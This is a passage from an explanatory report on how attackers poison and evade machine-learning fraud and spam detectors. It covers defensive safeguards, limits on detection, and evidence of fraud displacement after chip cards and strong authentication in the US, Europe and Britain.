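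According to Huang and colleagues, the method substantially reduces the effect of outliers and can reject poisoned training data. But it relies on a median, which no longer resists tampering if an attacker can alter more than half of the measurements.

### Poisoning disguised as drift

A system that watches for drift gives poisoners something else to exploit. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, study planted data that imitates real change. It can do three kinds of harm:

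- When nothing has really changed, it sets off a false alarm, and the system replaces a good model with one trained on the attacker's data.
- During a real change, it contradicts the new data and slows or prevents adaptation.
- When labels are scarce, it looks new and informative, so analysts spend their time on it. This works even if they label every planted example correctly.

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish scattered bad examples from groups of planted examples that resemble each other. Outlier filters may remove some of the scattered examples. A group of similar examples looks like a new product or a new kind of customer, and can trigger a drift alarm by itself.

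One study tested five standard drift detectors on twelve data streams, including one of network intrusions and one of attacks by hijacked household devices. One experiment gave between 5% and 25% of the examples a wrong label, chosen at random. At 5% and 10%, performance dropped but remained acceptable. At higher rates, all five detectors began to fail, and in many cases the classifier they were meant to keep up to date did little better than guessing. Another experiment inserted between 10 and 100 artificial groups of 250 examples each, which is at most about 2.5% of a stream of a million examples.

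One proposed drift detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and raises an alarm when its errors follow a new trend. It limits the influence of extreme examples and ignores features that look corrupted. Its performance did not drop sharply on any stream, even with 25% of the labels wrong. However, the wrong labels were random, which resembles careless labelling more than a planned attack, and the simulated attacker never adapted to the new detector.

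Korycki and Krawczyk expect real drift to become steadily more common in a data stream, and attacks to appear intermittently and make up a small part of the stream. However, a patient attacker can also imitate a steady trend, as in the Boiling Frog attack.

### Why fast adaptation gives poison more weight

Retraining quickly on recent data shortens the time that each new disguise works, but it also increases the influence of examples that attackers have just planted. If a bank trains one classifier on 3,000 recently investigated alerts and another on 3 million older payments, 30 planted payments would make up 1% of the first training set but only 0.001% of the second.

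Huang and colleagues describe earlier research on a simple anomaly detector for which the trade-off is easy to calculate. The detector accepts any input within a distance r of the average of its training data. To move that average, an attacker sends inputs just inside the limit, always on the same side.

If the detector keeps all its data and starts with n examples, the first planted input moves the average by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After m inputs it has moved by about r × ln(1 + m/n). Moving it by k times r therefore takes about n(eᵏ − 1) inputs, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. If the detector instead gives each new input a fixed weight α and lets old data fade, every planted input moves the average by αr, and the attacker needs only k/α. With n = 1,000, the numbers are:

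| Distance moved | All data kept | Each new input has a weight of 0.1% | Each new input has a weight of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1,700 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2r | 6,400 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 5r | 147,000 | 5,000 | 500 |

A detector that keeps all its past training data is much harder for an attacker to shift, but it is just as slow to adapt to legitimate changes in traffic. If legitimate traffic shifts by 5r, the detector will raise false alarms for a very long time.

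These figures assume that only the attacker supplies new data. In practice, legitimate inputs keep pulling the average back. If the attacker supplies a share p of the new data and legitimate behaviour stays the same, the two pulls balance at a distance of r × p/(1 − p). With a tenth of the data, the attacker can move the average by only 0.11r, and with half of it, by r. The weight given to new inputs affects only how quickly the average reaches this limit. Limiting the attacker's share can therefore protect the detector better than slowing its adaptation.

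This limit no longer holds if the detector moves so far that it rejects many legitimate inputs, because those inputs then drop out of the training data and stop pulling the detector back. The operator also has to control false alarms. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* examines both constraints for this type of detector. It finds that poisoning is effective when the attacker is unconstrained, but suitable constraints can make it arbitrarily difficult.

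### Safeguards from collection to release

The operator can start by recording which account or machine sent each training example, when it arrived, who labelled it, and which version of the detector selected it. If an account turns out to have been hijacked, the operator can remove every example it sent and retrain from scratch. These records are less useful when attackers use the accounts of real customers with long, honest histories. They also don't help much with samples from public collections, where anyone may have uploaded the file.

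The operator can also limit how much each account or source contributes. In the webmail example, the provider could count a group of accounts that always vote together as a single vote. The 400 false votes would then count as one, against 40 honest ones. Knowing how much poisoned data a detector can tolerate helps the operator choose a limit. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of planted examples an attacker would need against three common methods.

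An operator that trains a detector on data from many customers can also screen each customer's contribution. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes this for a shared model of which programs normally launch which others. The company discards unusual contributions before they enter the model. An attacker can respond by spreading poisoned data over many sources and keeping each contribution close to average. Screening may also exclude an honest customer whose computers are unusual, so the detector never learns that customer's legitimate activity.

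After training, the operator can test the new version on a fixed set of examples that trusted staff have labelled and that attackers could not have influenced. This set has to be large. With 1,000 genuine messages, a doubling of the false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.4% means two extra errors, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 messages, the same doubling means 200 extra errors. But even a large set will miss an attack on one company's bids if it contains no similar messages. A fixed set also becomes outdated, so a model that has correctly learned new behaviour may do worse on it than the old model. The operator can add recent examples, chosen at random and checked by hand, and report the results for old and new examples separately.

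Before a new version of a detector is released, it can score the same live traffic as the old version while only the old one makes decisions. Staff then review the cases on which the two disagree. Comparing totals is not enough, because a poisoned filter may flag the usual number of messages but now include every message from one supplier. This comparison can miss slow poisoning because each version differs little from the last. If the operator tolerates a fall of two percentage points in the detection rate each week, the rate can drop from 90% to 70% in ten weeks without failing a check. Comparing the new version with one from several months ago would also reveal the total change, but drift unrelated to poisoning would contribute to it, so someone has to investigate the cause.

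The operator also needs to keep several earlier versions of the model to restore if a poisoned one gets through, each with its threshold, feature-processing code and a list of its training data. Unless the operator also removes the poison from the data, the next retraining will bring the problem back. If the poisoning was gradual, last week's version may also be affected, and the operator may have to go back months to find a clean one. That version will be vulnerable to the disguises attackers have found since, so the operator may need temporary rules to block the most common ones while a clean replacement trains.

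## Responding when retraining is not enough

Retraining promptly on clean data helps only while malicious and legitimate inputs still differ on the features the detector measures. Once attackers have removed those differences, the operator has to change something other than the model, such as what the system measures, what a customer must prove or how much an attacker can earn from one successful fraud.

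### A ceiling on detection

Let M be the distribution of malicious inputs over the detector's features, and L the distribution of legitimate ones. The detector flags some set of inputs, A, so its detection rate is M(A) and its false alarm rate is L(A). Let d be the total variation distance between M and L, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set. Then:

- Detection rate − false alarm rate = M(A) − L(A)
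- M(A) − L(A) ≤ d, because no set has a larger gap than d

A detector that makes random choices has the same ceiling, because its results are an average over sets like A.

If d is 0.3 and the false alarm rate is 0.1%, no detector can catch more than 30.1% of attacks. A bank with 200 frauds among 100,000 daily payments would therefore catch at most 60 of them, with about 100 false alarms. More training data can bring a model closer to this limit but cannot raise the limit, because the proof holds for a training set of any size.

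The best achievable result can also be far below the ceiling. Suppose 30% of frauds go to a merchant that no honest customer uses, and the rest look exactly like genuine payments. The bank can catch that 30% with no false alarms. Suppose instead that 65% of frauds and 35% of genuine payments happen at night, and nothing else distinguishes them. The distance is again 0.3, but to keep false alarms at 0.1%, the bank can flag only one night payment in 350, chosen at random, which catches 0.19% of fraud.

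A new feature can raise the limit on how well a detector can perform. If the bank finds a signal that appears in 60% of frauds and 0.05% of genuine payments, flagging every payment with that signal gives a gap of 59.95 percentage points between the share of frauds flagged and the share of genuine payments flagged, so d is now at least 0.5995.

### Data nullification

*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) introduced data nullification, in which d is close to zero. According to Sethi and Kantardzic, this happens when attackers learn enough about the training data to mimic legitimate inputs perfectly.

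When frauds and genuine payments have identical features, retraining can change whether the model passes or blocks them all, but it cannot separate them. Suppose a bank receives 100 such frauds and 1,000 such genuine payments a day. If the bank considers missing a fraud as bad as blocking a genuine payment, the retrained model will pass all 1,100. If the bank would accept more than ten false alarms to stop one fraud, the model will block all 1,100.

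Baqazi's slides, *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, summarise the 2013 paper's proposals. One is to train a separate classifier for each family of attacks, for example by comparing each family only with legitimate inputs. If fraudsters then defeat the model for fake invoices, the operator can adjust it without weakening the model for fake delivery notices.

Another proposal is to make the system respond reliably to experts' corrections. Ordinary training allows some errors on known examples to do better on new ones, so a retrained model may still miss an attack that an analyst has just labelled. Kantchelian and colleagues propose wrapping the model in a blacklist and a whitelist. A list of specific files or account numbers also uses information that the model's features may leave out, so it can catch attacks the model cannot, at least until the attacker switches to a new file or account.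 The two experiments that Baqazi summarises measure how time order affects malware detection, not how well these proposals work.

Kantchelian and colleagues also wanted human experts to do more than label examples and design features. An analyst who reads the case files might notice that every victim got a phone call shortly before paying, and could then suggest a change to the payment process, which labelling alone would not produce.

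### How to tell that the features have run out

The clearest sign is that fresh, correct labels no longer improve results on held-out cases. The operator can test this by training on increasing numbers of recently missed frauds and measuring each model on the same held-out ones, at the same false alarm rate. In this invented example, there are 500 held-out frauds:

| Fresh frauds used in training | Detection rate if retraining works | Detection rate if the features have run out |
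|---|---|---|
| 250 | 24% | 9% |
| 500 | 41% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 68% | 10% |

With 500 test cases, a rate of 10% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the last column shows no real improvement.

Mistaken labels can also keep retraining from improving detection, so a second analyst should relabel a sample. The model may also be too simple to use a real difference between fraudulent and legitimate cases, which the operator can check by trying a more flexible model. Or attackers may have changed their methods between the training and test periods. If the model does well on held-out frauds from the training weeks but badly on later ones, retraining works but happens too late to catch the new methods.

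None of these tests can prove that the classes are inseparable, because a better model might find a difference. Investigators can help by judging some cases from the model's features alone, then again with the full case file. If they succeed only with the file, it probably contains the signal the detector lacks.

### Remedies compared

Making a model robust against evasion usually reduces its accuracy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that this trade-off may be unnecessary where other design choices can remove the risk. The main choices are:

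| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost | Likely counter-move |
|---|---|---|---|
| New signals that attackers cannot cheaply control | Adds a difference between fraud and genuine activity | Data sharing, integration and loss of privacy | Use a channel that the signal does not cover |
| Stronger identity checks | Makes stolen details insufficient | An extra step; abandoned purchases | Persuade the real customer to pay; look for exemptions |
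| Delays and limits on value | Gives people time to notice; reduces the gain | Urgent genuine payments wait | Split payments; prepare the victim for the delay |
| Less feedback to probers | Makes probing slower | Honest people cannot tell what went wrong | Infer the rules from which attempts succeed |
| Withheld features | Keeps some evidence that attackers have no reason to disguise yet | Lower accuracy until the operator uses them | Imitate legitimate inputs in every respect |
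| Randomised decisions | Makes each probe less informative | Inconsistent treatment of similar people | Repeat each probe |

New signals and identity checks can improve the best detection a system can achieve. Withheld features can do the same once the operator uses them, provided attackers' inputs don't already match legitimate ones on those features. Delays and limits reduce the damage from each missed fraud but don't change how well the system can detect fraud. Random decisions and vague refusals slow down attackers who are still learning how to avoid detection, but do little against those whose inputs already match legitimate ones.

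Listing how hard each change is for attackers can help the operator choose new signals, as can comparing an email's visible text with its source. For payment scams, the useful information is often held outside the bank. UK Finance describes Scams Signal, a British scheme in which mobile networks send banks signals in real time. It also reports that sharing intelligence with a large online platform raised detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. In the speech *Strengthening the security of European payments*, Beau (2026), a deputy governor of France's central bank, says France has had a system for authenticating callers' numbers since late 2024. But only 17% of authorised push payment fraud in Britain starts through telecoms, and a scammer who can no longer fake a bank's phone number can use a messaging app.

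Sometimes talking to the customer is the best way to detect fraud. UK Finance describes two vulnerable customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and returned to their bank branch after the company demanded another £15,000. An identity check would have approved the payment, since the customers were who they said they were. But a member of staff called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in their van. In 2025, the scheme that trains staff to do this led to 12,034 emergency calls and prevented £58.8 million in theft, or about £4,900 per call.

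### The burden on honest users

Those figures do not include how many customers had to answer questions about genuine payments. An operator should estimate this burden before adding a control. Suppose the bank holds large first payments to new recipients for 24 hours. The hold affects 2,000 payments a day, of which 40 are fraudulent and worth $3,000 each. If half the victims realise in time that they are being defrauded, the hold saves $60,000 a day and delays 1,960 honest payments. It saves about $31 per honest payment delayed, so it is worthwhile only if the average delay does less than $31 of harm. The harm also varies widely, since a day's wait may not matter to someone buying a sofa but could make a house purchase fall through.

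Vague refusal messages mostly affect honest people. If a bank refuses 500 payments a day and 340 are genuine, 68% of the messages go to customers who have done nothing wrong. The bank can reduce the harm by letting customers confirm their identity and ask for a review, without revealing which feature caused the refusal.

Random decisions can do even more harm. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, give the example of a filter that returns its correct answer only 80% of the time. At the bank, such a filter would refuse about 20,000 genuine payments a day. Choosing at random among several accurate models does much less harm. But Sethi and colleagues argue that randomisation still reveals too much to a persistent attacker, who can eventually produce inputs indistinguishable from legitimate ones.

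### The dispute over secrecy

Critics of hidden features cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Probing, former employees and leaked documents can reveal a detector's rules. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest people to challenge a decision and for outsiders to find mistakes.

Sethi and colleagues acknowledge the principle but still recommend hiding how important each feature is, because if an attacker defeats a model that uses every informative feature, the operator may have no remaining differences between malicious and legitimate activity to retrain on.

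Kerckhoffs's principle allows one secret, the key, as long as it is easy to replace. Withheld features can be replaced like a key, because there are 184,756 ways to withhold ten features out of 20 and the operator can choose a new set at each retraining, as Predict-Detect can. But withholding features doesn't stop an attacker who imitates legitimate inputs on all 20, because that attacker doesn't need to know which ten are hidden. It therefore works best when full imitation is difficult. An operator can plan as if attackers knew the main rules, while keeping scores, thresholds and reserve features private.

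### Chip cards and remote fraud in the United States

When a new control makes one kind of fraud harder, criminals may give up or move elsewhere. Payment controls provide a natural experiment because countries introduced them at known times and published fraud figures from before and after.

A payment card's chip generates a new code for each purchase, which makes the card very hard to copy. From October 2015, American card networks held most shops liable for fraud on chip cards if they had not installed chip terminals. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, a Federal Reserve study, report what happened next:

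| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip payments as a share of in-person card spending | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Fraud per $10,000 of card spending | $13.55 | $13.46 |

This looks like almost complete displacement. The study's fraud rates imply that remote spending grew by about 11%. At the 2015 rate, that growth would have added roughly $0.37 billion of remote fraud. The remaining increase of $0.80 billion is close to the $0.77 billion fall in in-person fraud.

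However, Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed, a regional Federal Reserve bank, examined a longer series for debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Remote fraud rose from $14.30 to $16.90 per $10,000 between 2013 and 2015, before the change, and by less than $2 over the next two years. If chip cards had pushed many fraudsters online, the rate should have risen faster after the change. These figures exclude credit cards, where displacement may have been greater. Remote fraud rates did surge in many other countries after they introduced chips, but Australia and France later lowered theirs with measures such as stronger authentication and better fraud models.

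American criminals also had less reason to move, because they could still commit fraud in shops. On the same networks, counterfeit fraud fell from $9.00 per $10,000 in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then returned to $9.10 by 2021. The Kansas City Fed suggests that the rise came partly from counterfeit cards with damaged chips, which made terminals fall back on the magnetic stripe. These networks also did not require a PIN, and fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled. By 2023, in-person fraud on them was $14.20 per $10,000, compared with $1.00 in Australia and $0.70 in the European Economic Area (EEA), according to *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026).

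The choice of measure can make a control look much better than it is. SecurityWeek reported Visa's finding that counterfeit fraud cases fell by 70% between December 2015 and September 2017 as shops upgraded. The debit figures show a much smaller fall, and Visa's period ends before the rebound. By 2021, in-person debit fraud on the larger networks cost merchants $7.90 per $10,000 and card issuers only $4.30. The issuers' share had fallen even though total fraud had risen, so a bank that tracked only its own losses could also have concluded that the controls were working.

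### Strong authentication and manipulated payers in Europe

European rules require strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, with exceptions such as small contactless purchases. The customer must give two kinds of proof, such as a password and a registered phone. For remote payments, the authentication code works only for a specific amount and recipient. This stops a thief from using the code for another payment, but does not protect a customer who mistakes a fraudster for a genuine recipient.

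The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, finds that in 2024 the fraud rate for card payments within the European Economic Area was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. For bank transfers, the rate was higher with strong authentication. Banks use it on the riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts. Neither comparison measures the effect of strong authentication, because the payments with and without it differ in other ways.

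The report also suggests that fraudsters may be targeting exempt payments, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. Remote card payments without strong authentication generally have higher fraud rates than card payments overall. That overall rate includes purchases in shops, where fraud is rare. A fairer comparison is with all remote card payments, which have a fraud rate of 0.091%. The rates for different kinds of exempt remote payments range from 0.01% to 0.17%, so some are below that average and some are above it.

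A comparison over time provides better evidence that authentication works. Beau says that fraud on online card payments in France fell by half between 2018 and 2025, to a record low. Over the same period, fraudsters increasingly persuaded account holders to make payments themselves, and this type of fraud surged in France from 2021. Across the EEA, it accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024.

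A change in fraudsters' methods probably explains little of that shift in shares. Fraudulent transfers totalled €2.5 billion in 2024, 24% more than the year before. Manipulation therefore grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while other transfer fraud fell only from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion. Most of the growth in manipulation that year cannot have replaced other transfer fraud, and card fraud also rose, by 4%. Some fraudsters may have switched earlier, when strong authentication was new, but the published series starts in 2022. The EBA and ECB also point to social networks, which help fraudsters find and groom victims.

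Manipulation fraud does not always grow when other fraud becomes harder. The French Banking Federation's *Payment method fraud* reports that it fell 2% in France in the first half of 2024, to €179 million, though the definition used also includes some fraudulent online banking transfers. The EBA (2025) concludes that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, but manipulation requires new measures.

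### Displacement and growth in Britain

British losses from unauthorised payments fell by about £37 million in 2025, while losses from authorised push payment scams rose by about £92 million, based on the totals and percentages in FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. Even if all £37 million had moved into scams, it would account for only 40% of the rise. Losses from investment scams alone grew by about £63 million. Remote card fraud also rose, by 3% to £423.5 million, according to Computer Weekly.

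Fraudsters may also have switched from some types of scam to others. UK Finance reports record low losses from invoice fraud and from criminals posing as banks, police or company bosses, which it credits to prevention and customer education. It also reports record high losses from purchase, investment and romance scams. But the company BioCatch counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025, which suggests scamming also grew overall.

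Britain's reimbursement rules are another possible cause. In the first year of the rules, banks refunded 88% of covered losses, which gives victims a stronger reason to report scams. But the consumer group Which? points to sharp increases in transfers within the same bank and abroad, which the rules do not cover. Banks may be checking covered transfers more carefully and pushing scammers towards the others. The increase in transfers abroad may also reflect growth in types of fraud that use them more, such as investment scams.

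An operator can test a new control more cleanly by giving it to a random half of customers, but displacement can distort that result too. Suppose each half normally suffers 100 frauds a month. After the change, the protected half suffers 50 and the other half 150. Comparing the two halves makes it seem that the control cut fraud by two thirds, although the total is still 200. The operator should also compare the total with earlier months, and with a region or product that the same fraudsters are unlikely to target.
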